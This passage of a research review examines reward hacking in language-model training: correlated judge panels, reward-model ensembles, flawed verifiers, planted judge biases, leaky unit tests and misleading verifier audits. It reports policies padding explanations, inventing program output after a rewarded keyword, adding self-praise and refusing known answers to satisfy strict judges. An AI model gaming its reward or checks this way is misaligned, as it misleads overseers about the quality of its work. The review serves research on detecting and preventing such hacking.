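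More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, and also tried a standard method that estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of votes. Across four datasets, these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. A third method, which uses the correlations, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

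In September 2026, Hossain and colleagues published a similar study with different judges and data. Their main panel chose between pairs of answers. Its ten members came from prompting five small open-weight models in two styles each. The table compares this panel with Kohli's and with two others that Hossain and colleagues tested.

| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
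| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 |

The GPT, Claude and Grok panel is the closest to the one Mahmoud and colleagues used. Its members were right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The panel's low effective number means that the second and third judges add little to the first. The panel's majority was still right on 93% of pairs, slightly more than the mixed panel of eleven.

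Treating correlated votes as separate evidence can also lead to wrong conclusions. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of answers and tested whether the ten judges significantly preferred one side. In 28% of the samples, the preference was significant if every vote counted as a separate observation but not if each pair counted once.

Adding many more judges does not solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same kinds of task as Kohli and still got only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. The number rose to as much as 3.75 when they measured how closely the panel's split of votes matched the split among people, so it depends partly on what the panel is for. Choosing judges more carefully did help. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones that made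 different mistakes slightly raised the panel's accuracy.

Nobody has published the error correlation of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, but its three judges probably share many errors, because they agree closely with one another and match human experts no better together than separately. Each judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and scientific experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. The judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, and both the strong training judge and the panel's unanimous verdict scored just over 80. This evidence is limited, because the two comparisons used different answers and different measures, and human experts disagree with one another about as much as the panel disagrees with them.

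Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Judge j's score for an answer is q + eⱼ, where q is the answer's true quality and eⱼ is the judge's error. If the true quality were instead q + h and every judge's error were eⱼ − h, all the scores would stay the same, and so would every statistic computed from them, including how much the judges disagree. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside information or an extra assumption.

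Afrin and Shihab also work out how much averaging helps against a search for high scores. If each of Kohli's nine judges had an error variance of 1, 0.391 of it would be shared among the judges and 0.609 would be individual. Averaging reduces the individual part to 0.068 but not the shared part, so the total is 0.459. If the errors have no heavy tails, the winner among n answers is overrated by at most √(2v ln n) on average, where v is the variance of the average error. Nine such judges would lower that limit by about a third compared with one judge, while nine independent judges would lower it by two thirds.

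### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers had run into the same limit a few years earlier, when they trained policies against ensembles of several reward models at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the 2022 experiment with a gold model, but with five reward models instead of one. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

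mean − λ × variance

If an answer fools one of five reward models and scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, the mean is 3 and the variance is 4. With λ = 0.5, its penalized mean is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, lower than that of an answer that scores 2 from every model. With either the lowest score or the penalized mean, the gold score never declined in best-of-n, even with 12,500 answers to choose from and a quarter of the training comparisons deliberately mislabelled. Reinforcement learning needed a small KL penalty as well as this ensemble scoring to prevent a decline.

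None of these rules protects against an answer that all five models mistakenly score 7. Coste and colleagues built all five from the same pretrained language model and trained them on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, so the models could easily share such errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much shared pretraining matters. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then made five reward models from each. In one summarization test, ensembles with different pretraining won 90% of comparisons with the original policy, versus 87% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85% for single reward models.

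Different pretraining seeds reduced the shared errors but did not remove them. Training a policy for helpfulness turned about half its answers into lists, although only about 8% of the answers people had preferred were lists. Summaries doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. Individual members and the whole ensemble rewarded the same habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models' scores differ usefully on answers similar to their training data, but can all be wrong in the same direction on answers far from it.

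### Panels and training pressure

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel detected the hacking under the weak judge despite shared errors. The panel's reward levelled off while the training reward kept rising, and its peak came within 100 steps of the HealthBench peak. A reference judge can reveal a decline without being right about every answer. *Rubric Dropout*, which used a single stronger judge from another developer in the same way, points out that a fixed bias moves the judge's whole curve up or down by the same amount, so it can't make the curve turn downward while the training reward rises. The argument fails if the judge's errors change as the policy changes, as happened with the fooled gold judge in the previous section.

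Correlations between judges on ordinary answers may also differ from their correlations on answers that training has produced. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how similarly their reward models ranked a policy's answers while the policy trained against one of them. The similarity fell during training, especially between models with different pretraining, because the policy was finding flaws peculiar to its own reward model. A panel can therefore be more useful against reward hacking than its effective number of judges on a fixed test suggests.

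A panel can also be less useful if the policy finds a flaw that the judges share. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) mentions an experiment by Zhou in which policies trained on school mathematics got better at convincing a judge without becoming more accurate. Their wrong answers also convinced judges from other model families. High agreement or low error correlation on ordinary answers would not have ruled this out. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between votes fell and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even as the majority became less reliable, because the errors were concentrated in a few judges.

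The most direct evidence comes from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), which used judges as the training reward. The policies learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A learned judge decided whether each answer was correct. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The judge had to be strict, because policies trained with a lenient one never learned to say "I don't know".

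One strict judge accepted only answers that it rated more than 98% likely to be correct. Its confidence was slightly lower for former countries. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic. Among 750 training questions, a Llama policy correctly named the capital of a former state 12 times, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. On questions that weren't used in training, the trained policy refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it could name before training. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it still got 94% of the refused ones right.

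A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, did little better. The majority rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and policies trained on its verdicts refused to name at least 85% of the capitals they had known. If the same five judges had served as a reference panel, they would also have rejected most of the correct capitals, so the refusals would have looked like an improvement. Overall accuracy and the share of refusals did not reveal the loss either. Yue and Vance found the loss by testing the policies on capitals whose correct names they already had.

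## Training beside an exact checker

In some tasks, a program can compute the correct score for anything the policy writes, so researchers do not need a list of known answers like Yue and Vance's. They can compare a flawed training reward with the correct score at every step. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built such a task from access rules, which determine whether a software agent may use a tool.

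Each request in the task has ten features, such as the user's role, whether the user has logged in and whether the message contains credentials. An ordered list of rules, called a gate, allows or blocks the request. Each feature has only a few possible values, so there are 124,416 possible requests, and a program can compute the gate's decision on all of them. The policy must explain a decision in two to four sentences.

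### Computing the right reasons

A set of features is a sufficient reason for a decision if the gate decides the same way on every request that shares those features. It is minimal if leaving out any one feature would make it insufficient. Suppose a gate blocks interns who have not logged in and allows everything else. The minimal sufficient reason for blocking a request is the user's role and the missing login. The role alone is not sufficient, because the gate allows interns who have logged in.

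The program scores an explanation on two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall, R, is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. The score is

2PR / (P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. In the example, an explanation that cites the role and the login scores 1. An explanation that cites those two features and six irrelevant ones has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.4.

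This involves no learned judge. A fixed program finds the cited features by matching phrases, though this step is less certain than the rest because the researchers checked it with a language model rather than people.

### Seven flawed verifiers

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven flawed versions of the exact score. For each one, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 150 steps on 12 gates. The flawed version supplied the reward, and the exact program scored every explanation without influencing the training. Before training, the policy had a true score of 0.731 on 96 requests from four reserved gates. Where the table gives two scores for the same setting, they come from separate runs.

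| Verifier that supplied the reward | How it works | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | As described above | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the word "allowed" or "blocked" | 0.714 |
| Noise | Randomly changes whether each feature counts as cited | 0.821 at a 5% rate; 0.678 and 0.648 at 15%; 0.641 at 30% |
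| Coarse categories | Treats similar features as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Uses a gate with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Learned judge | Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.865 |

A policy can exploit the sufficiency verifier by padding its explanations with extra features. Once the cited features determine the decision, citing more cannot change it, much as adding parameters in refinement cannot worsen the best attainable fit. A text that cites all ten features therefore always gets a full score, and listing everything is easier than finding the right reason. In the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on the reserved gates while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 during training, whereas under the exact score it fell from 5.3 to 3.9. One late explanation cited eight features,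 of which three mattered, and scored 1.00 on the sufficiency verifier and 0.55 on the exact one. The explanations had not become longer, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

The outcome-only verifier failed because it soon stopped providing a useful training signal. The policy wrote eight explanations of each decision, and nearly all of them named the decision correctly. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight got the same reward, so none scored above the average and training had nothing to reinforce. The verifier gave a perfect score while the quality of the reasons stayed about the same.

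Random noise made the reward less informative but gave the policy nothing to exploit. At a noise rate of 15%, the verifier got at least one of the ten features wrong in about 80% of explanations, and the policy ended below its starting point. The result also depended on the training algorithm. In an earlier version that didn't limit the size of each update, the same noise drove the true score down to 0.083.

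The learned judge did no measurable harm, with a final score of 0.865 against an average of 0.871 for the two exact runs. But it had a much narrower job than the judges in the previous sections. Anthropic's Claude Haiku only listed the features that each explanation cited, and the program still compared the list with the computed reasons. The result comes from one run and provides little evidence about judges that rate an answer as a whole.

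### Selection error

Before training, the learned judge had looked unsafe because it gave the policy's explanations an average score of 0.884, when their true average was 0.731. But a verifier can give scores that are too high or too low overall and still rank explanations correctly, and this kind of training mostly uses the ranking within each group of eight. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured selection error, the probability that a verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations with different true scores. A tie in the verifier's scores counts as half an error.

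The intern example shows how to calculate it. Suppose login status has only two values, and the sufficiency score is the share of requests with the cited features that get the same decision.

| Explanation | True score | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Cites role and login | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Cites role only | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Cites role, login and six irrelevant features | 0.40 | 1.0 |

The verifier correctly ranks the first explanation above the second. It ties the first with the third, which counts as half an error, and ranks the third above the second, which counts as a full error. Its selection error on these three pairs is 1.5/3, or 0.5, the same as random guessing would average.

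For the real audit, which needed no policy, the researchers wrote six kinds of explanation for each of 60 requests. One kind was accurate, and the others cited half the reason, every feature, no features or only irrelevant features, or gave the wrong decision. The selection error was 0.50 for the outcome-only verifier, 0.21 for the sufficiency verifier and at most 0.04 for the outdated gates, even though one of those gates made the wrong decision on 10% of all requests.

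Selection error alone does not determine the kind of failure. It also matters whether the verifier tends to score too high or too low, and how often its scores differ within a group, which a short trial run can measure. Verifiers that ranked badly and scored too high led to padding, as long as their scores differed often enough to teach anything. Those that ranked badly and scored too low wasted part of the training, and those that ranked well did little harm. In the original runs, the loss of true score compared with exact training was roughly

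loss = β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps in which the scores differed. The coefficient β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. For the first sufficiency run, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.207, and the actual loss was 0.204. For the outcome-only run, it gives less than half the actual loss.

This was only partly a prediction, because the researchers fitted the formula to finished runs and took its selection errors from an audit they carried out after those runs. An earlier audit had given similar figures for most of the verifiers but had not covered the learned judge. The real test of the formula was repeating the experiment with different software and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini.

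The same kinds of failure recurred. All ten new sufficiency runs ended below their exact counterparts, seven of them by more than two standard errors, and the recall-only verifier again led to padding. But the losses from the sufficiency verifier were only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. For one run, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311 and the actual loss was 0.084. In the researchers' tests, neither the number of trained parameters nor the numerical precision explained the difference. They found that a policy can be too weak to exploit a flaw, since Phi's loss rose from 0.017 to 0.087 when it started from a better version. A developer can therefore use an audit like this to learn which failure to look for, but not how large it will be.

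The audit also depends on its examples. It revealed the sufficiency verifier's weakness to padding because the researchers had included padded explanations. A developer who had not thought to include them would have rated the verifier much more highly.

Even the exact score can fail to reveal padding in a different setting. On five sets of rules from real software, the policy that had learned to pad got the highest overall score of the six versions tested, 0.779, although the differences were within the margin of error. It covered 96.5% of the relevant reasons, and citing everything lowered its precision only slightly on these rules. Reporting precision and recall separately makes padding easier to see.

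### Planting biases in a judge

Few tasks have a true score that a program can compute. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead added a known flaw to an ordinary judge. Their reward was

reward = clean score + 0.5b

where the clean score comes from a judge with a rubric, and b is 1 if the answer contains a planted feature and 0 if not. The features were particular words, a friendly tone, praise for the answer itself and a fixed format. The researchers tried all four in training on medical questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of tasks about following instructions.

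Wang and colleagues planted a known error, as crystallographers did when they deliberately mistraced protein chains. The crystallographers were testing whether the score would reveal an error in the protein model, whereas Wang and colleagues put the error in the score itself to see whether the policy would find it. Their clean score comes from a language model, so it is less certain than the enumeration of requests. Two of the researchers rescored answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

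Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the reward had clearly moved away from the clean score and the planted feature had become common among the answers with the highest rewards.

| Planted feature | Training tasks | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
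| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Tone | VerInstruct | Never | |
| Format | HealthBench | Never | |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is the odds that a good answer had the feature divided by the odds that a poor one did. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones have the feature, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9), or 2.25. Within each set of tasks, features with higher odds ratios came into use sooner. Training for quality probably made those features more common, which gave the policy more chances to earn the bonus. There were only six runs, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

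The policy never exploited tone on VerInstruct or format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were so rare in those tasks that the policy hardly produced them, and that longer training might change this. The self-praise bonus was the most damaging on HealthBench, though a developer who had stopped after 400 steps would have concluded that it was harmless. Training with the clean score raised the policy's result from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

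The researchers also built an auditing agent, a language model with tools for reading and analysing training records. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the clean scores or the planted feature. The agent compared early answers with late ones to identify what the policy was probably exploiting, counted how often this appeared and searched for the step at which it became common. It flagged all six exploited runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time, missed three of the six runs, and giving them the rewards did not help. A closing sentence that praises the answer may look normal by itself, but it is suspicious if it was rare early in training and later appears in most high-reward answers.

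Wang and colleagues tested the agent only on runs that the policy had exploited, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. Testing it on the two runs without exploitation would have been a natural first step. The planted features were also fairly obvious, and a shortcut in an answer's reasoning could be much harder to find by counting.

### Unit tests, answer matchers and proof checkers

Developers who train models on mathematics or programming usually rely on checkers that nobody has deliberately damaged. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the mistakes these checkers make and how those mistakes affect training.

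Answer matchers compare a final answer with a key, and they mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A matcher that compares text may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based matchers accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of all correct answers. On general science questions, they accept as few as 35% of correct answers. Four configurations of widely used matchers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. Matchers also occasionally accept wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

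Unit tests run a program on sample inputs, so they miss errors that appear only on other inputs. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real software, a search found an incorrect fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled. When a language model wrote more tests to catch errors the existing ones missed, 62% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

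A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. But the proof establishes only the formal statement, which somebody first has to translate from the original problem. Suppose a problem is about even numbers, and the translator accidentally requires each number to be both even and odd. No such number exists, so any claim about all such numbers is true, and the proof takes one line. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but the original problem remains unsolved. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five sets of formal problems that reported 4,833 faults, including empty statements like this one and statements that nobody could prove. As with the rubrics that left out false claims, a stricter checker does not help when the error is in what it is given to check.

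### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

These error rates are poor predictors of what happens in training. Gupta and Joshi's main finding is that the harm depends less on how often a verifier is wrong than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the verifier's errors.

Random errors are the easier case to analyse. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, and the difference is

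J = 1 − a − b

As long as J is positive, correct answers get higher rewards on average than incorrect ones, so training moves in the right direction but more slowly. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2, and their Qwen policy still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the errors. But a Llama policy collapsed when they reversed 30% of the rewards, and in another experiment with a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered scores by up to 31 percentage points.

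The formula assumes that a and b stay the same while the policy changes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when a and b also change. Their policies learned to add and subtract decimals, in problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always check the answers. The researchers built errors into the verifier that supplied the reward.

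In two of the tests, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and still mostly did the arithmetic. Its accuracy stopped at 64%, compared with 86% for a policy trained on correct rewards. When the word was "python", the policy wrote a short program, which it couldn't run, and then made up the output. Its accuracy fell below 1%. Both words earned full reward, but accuracy fell much further with "python" because the policy invented the program's output instead of doing the arithmetic.

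Egashira and colleagues measured this connection by taking answers from before training that contained a phrase and averaging how much better or worse they were than their group. Common phrases that went with worse answers led to collapse. When the phrase went with better answers, accuracy usually improved for a while and then stopped improving. Rare phrases that went with worse answers tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. This may also be why some of the biases planted by Wang and colleagues took so long to matter.

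Two further tests show that more frequent verifier errors are not always more harmful. In one, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at the start included almost all the correct ones. The Qwen policy switched to Chinese and went on learning, with only a delay. In the other, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a set range on either side of the correct number. Limiting the range to one side halved it and reduced the initial error rate, but the results got worse, probably because the verifier now pushed the policy towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

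Using the exact checker for part of the training helped, but how often it was needed depended on the error. When accuracy had stopped improving, an exact reward at every tenth step restored most of the progress. Preventing a collapse required an exact reward at every second step, and even then the policy usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

Gupta and Joshi warn that the evidence for their main finding is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

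### Leaky tests that did little harm

A verifier can make the same mistake every time without giving the policy anything useful to learn. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small programming models on 250 tasks from MBPP, a standard collection of short Python problems. Zhang rewarded one group using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using a separate set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang used the larger set to score both groups on tasks held out from training.

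The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on the reserved tasks the two groups differed by only 0.2 points, with a likely upper limit of 0.75. A large gap between the training reward and a stricter check therefore does not prove that the policy has become worse.

The larger set of tests was also an imperfect standard. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main model that had earned a reward but failed the larger set, and found that about 48% were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, including faulty tests, invalid inputs and running out of time.

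One reason for the small effect is that correct and incorrect programs earned the same reward if both passed, so the reward gave no advantage to the incorrect ones when a group contained both. The incorrect programs also had little in common. In the largest recurring source of undeserved reward, all 55 incorrect programs were different, and the untrained models had already made the same kinds of mistake. The word "python" earned a reward on every sum, but a mistake that three tests missed on one problem usually didn't earn a reward on the next.

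Zhang could predict where the undeserved rewards would occur by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both sets of tests on them. During training, 46% of the rewarded programs on the flagged tasks failed the larger set, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Fixing the tests for the worst 18 tasks would remove about half of the undeserved reward. As with selection error, the audit showed where the problem was but not how much damage it would do.

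The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps. When two of the three model families trained for 800 steps, the share of undeserved reward did not grow, although the measurements for one family were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase.

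## An audit that weakens as the policy improves

Arunkumar and colleagues audited their verifiers on prepared explanations, and Zhang audited unit tests on programs from untrained models. Because a verifier can fail on answers unlike those it learned from, a developer could instead repeat the audit during training, on the policy's latest outputs, and retrain the verifier whenever its score drops. But *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a verifier's score on one natural form of this audit falls as the policy improves, even if the verifier is perfect.

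### Two conditions and one score

Suppose an answer succeeds only if it meets two conditions, F and M. In a mathematics task, F could be that the final answer is in a box, where a program can find it, and M could be that the answer is correct. The developer has a separate verifier for each condition. To audit the F verifier, the developer checks how well its scores separate successful answers from failed ones.

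A common measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. (If answers can only succeed or fail, the AUC is one minus the selection error from the previous section.)

Let q be the share of failures that already satisfy F. A randomly chosen failure breaks F with probability 1 − q, and the verifier then ranks the success higher with some probability A_own. With probability q, the failure satisfies F and breaks only M, and the verifier ranks the success higher with probability A_cross. Adding the two cases gives

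AUC = (1 − q)A_own + qA_cross

Only A_own measures what the verifier is for. A perfect verifier for F gives one score to everything that satisfies F and a lower score to everything else, so its A_own is 1. It ties every success with every failure that breaks only M, so its A_cross is 0.5. Its AUC is therefore

(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

If 20% of failures satisfy F, the perfect verifier scores 0.90. If the policy learns to satisfy F almost always but still makes other mistakes, q, the share of failures that satisfy F, might rise to 0.97, and the same verifier would score 0.515, barely better than guessing. The check then has little left to catch, as happened with Ramachandran outliers once programs restrained the angles. Here, though, the policy really has stopped making most of the errors that the check detects.

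### A format verifier that seemed to fail

Cieślak and Łubiński observed this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They trained a Qwen policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of the policy's own answers and makes the higher-scoring one more probable. One verifier scored the box and another scored correctness.

| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
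| Answers in a box | 42% | 98% |
| Answers in a box and correct | 30% | 65% |
| Failures that are in a box (q) | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| AUC of the format verifier | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| AUC of an exact format check | 0.922 | 0.519 |
| A_own of the format verifier | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The format verifier still separated successes from real format failures almost perfectly, even though its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The AUC of an exact check, which cannot misjudge the format, fell by nearly as much. A developer who saw only the verifier's AUC would wrongly conclude that it had stopped working.

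After training, even a developer who knows q can't infer anything about A_own from the AUC alone. With q at 0.96, a perfect format verifier would have an AUC of 0.506 if its A_cross were 0.485, and a verifier that ranked every format failure above every success would have the same AUC if its A_cross were 0.527. Cieślak and Łubiński prove that the AUC doesn't restrict the possible values of A_own whenever q is at least as large as both the AUC and one minus the AUC.

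A low AUC can also occur because the verifier has failed, so the developer can't dismiss a falling AUC as harmless either. In another task, generators designed 3D-printed engines that had to be feasible to build and have the right mass. One generator, trained against the verifiers, produced designs that scored 0.9999 for feasibility, although only 1.8% were feasible.

A change in the kinds of failure doesn't always lower the AUC. In the engine task, a feasible design had to be printable and short enough to fit the available space. Training fixed most of the printing problems, so the share of infeasible designs that were printable but too long rose from less than a tenth to between 21% and 93%, depending on the run. But the verifier's AUC for feasibility stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 because it could detect both problems. The AUC collapses only if the verifier cannot rank the failures that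 remain, and we shouldn't expect a verifier for F to rank failures of M.

The problem also depends on the developer comparing the verifier's scores with overall success. A developer who has reliable labels for F can compare the scores with those instead. Cieślak and Łubiński do not claim that any published system uses the flawed audit to decide when to retrain a verifier, only that the ingredients are common. Rising q is realistic. They cite a study of rubric training in which 17% to 26% of criteria were already met by every answer from the current policy. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) likewise found that when a rubric stopped separating a policy's answers, it was almost always because all of them met its criteria.

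### When the worse verifier scores higher

The audit can also mislead a developer who is choosing between two verifiers. Suppose the first is better at recognizing failures of F, with an advantage of D_own in A_own. The second is worse at that but picks up some information about M, which gives it an advantage of D_cross in A_cross. By the formula for the AUC, the second verifier scores higher overall whenever

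q > D_own / (D_own + D_cross)

Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. A comment satisfied F if it showed no annoyance and M if it showed no gratitude. They trained a word-counting classifier for each condition, then added the two classifiers' scores to make a second candidate for judging annoyance.

| Measurement | Annoyance classifier | Sum of both classifiers |
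|---|---|---|
| A_own | 0.665 | 0.589 |
| A_cross | 0.238 | 0.765 |
| AUC for overall success | 0.442 | 0.681 |
| AUC for annoyance itself | 0.679 | 0.570 |

The annoyance classifier's A_cross is far below 0.5, presumably because grateful comments are seldom annoyed. The classifier rates them highly, but the audit counts them as failures. The sum's A_cross is 0.527 higher than the classifier's and its A_own is 0.076 lower, so the sum scores higher whenever q exceeds 0.076/0.603, or about 0.13. In these data q was 0.52, so the audit ranked the sum well ahead even though it was clearly worse at recognizing annoyance.

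This example shows that the reversal can happen in ordinary text, but not how often it does. Cieślak and Łubiński chose gratitude after trying other emotions. When they used disapproval, the sum led by only 0.006, which could have been chance. There was no reversal in the mathematics task, where the exact format check stayed slightly ahead of the learned verifier. In the engine task, however, an imperfect learned verifier scored 0.532 in the audit, higher than the 0.515 for an exact feasibility check.

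In general, a verifier that predicts overall success has the highest possible AUC. A developer who keeps choosing verifiers by this audit will therefore tend to replace a specialist with a general judge of success, even though the verifier is still meant to detect failures of F.

### Retraining on fresh outputs

The main experiment tested what happens when a developer acts on such an audit. Small language models chose the settings of a program that finds heartbeats in electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. F required the program to be valid and stay within limits on memory, computation and delay, and M required the program to find heartbeats accurately. The original verifiers for F had an AUC of 1.000 when predicting F itself on outputs from the untrained policies.

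Cieślak and Łubiński then trained Llama and Phi policies with DPO and looked at sets of 16 outputs that contained both successes and failures. Before training, 13% of Llama's sets and 36% of Phi's had no failures of F. After training, none of Llama's sets had any, and 64% to 72% of Phi's had none. The researchers retrained the verifiers on these new outputs in three ways:

- With success labels, an output counted as good only if it satisfied both F and M.
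- With F labels, it counted as good if it satisfied F.
- In the mixed version, they used F labels and added an equal number of outputs from the untrained policy, many of which broke F.

The table gives the resulting changes, averaged over ten splits of the patients into retraining and test sets. The last three columns show how well the verifiers judged F on outputs from the untrained policies.

| Policy and kind of verifier | Change in audit AUC, success labels | Change in AUC for F, success labels | Change in AUC for F, F labels | Change in AUC for F, mixed |
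|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, decision trees | −0.050 | −0.433 | −0.235 | 0.000 |
| Llama, neural network | +0.105 | −0.117 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Phi, decision trees | −0.012 | −0.481 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Phi, neural network | +0.042 | −0.091 | −0.006 | 0.000 |

Retraining with success labels made every verifier worse at its own task. On outputs from Gemma, which had supplied no training data, performance fell by 0.29 to 0.51. The audit AUC did not reliably reflect this decline, since it rose in two cases and fell in two. Cieślak and Łubiński had recorded six predictions before the experiment. Five held, but they had wrongly predicted that retraining would raise the audit AUC for Phi by at least 0.05. A developer who retrained because of a low audit result could therefore get another low result and retrain again.

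The wrong labels caused most of the harm. With the correct labels, only one of the four verifiers got much worse, so a shortage of failures can do harm but does not always. Adding old outputs prevented the decline in that case too.

Retraining with success labels also made the verifiers worse at choosing outputs. When the researchers used them to filter sets of 16 candidates, the share of chosen outputs that broke F rose by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points, and the success rate fell by 2.0 to 5.6 points.

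Cieślak and Łubiński also worked out the effect of a rule to retrain with success labels whenever the audit AUC drops by at least 0.05. The rule would have replaced all four verifiers, whereas one based on the AUC for F on the original outputs would have replaced none, because all four still judged F perfectly on those outputs. Replacing them would have lowered the verifiers' average AUC for F from 1.000 to 0.719 and the success rate from 53.0% to 49.1%.

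The verifiers were small, and a program could check F exactly, so nobody would need a learned verifier for it in practice. The ten divisions of patients overlapped, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate experiments would be. Cieślak and Łubiński did not retrain a language-model judge or train a policy against a retrained verifier, and they list both as limits of the study.

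### Keeping old failures

The remedy is to test each verifier directly on labelled examples of the failure it should detect, and to keep those examples after the policy stops producing them, because they are hard to collect later. If q is 0.97, only three in every 100 failures break F, so a developer would have to label about 3,300 failures to find 100 that do. If the policy no longer breaks F at all, labelling more failures won't find any.

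The mixed version of the ECG retraining used twice as much data as the others, so its success might have come partly from the extra data. A second GoEmotions experiment separates the effect of adding more data from the effect of adding relevant data. With all 303 annoyed comments in its training data, the annoyance classifier had an AUC of 0.679 for annoyance itself. With only eight of them, the AUC was 0.545. Adding 80 random comments, typically including four or five annoyed ones, raised it to 0.550, while adding 80 annoyed comments raised it to 0.606. A constructed test with news articles showed the same pattern. Removing most of the relevant failures lowered the AUC from 0.949 to 0.898, and restoring 80 of them raised it to 0.938.

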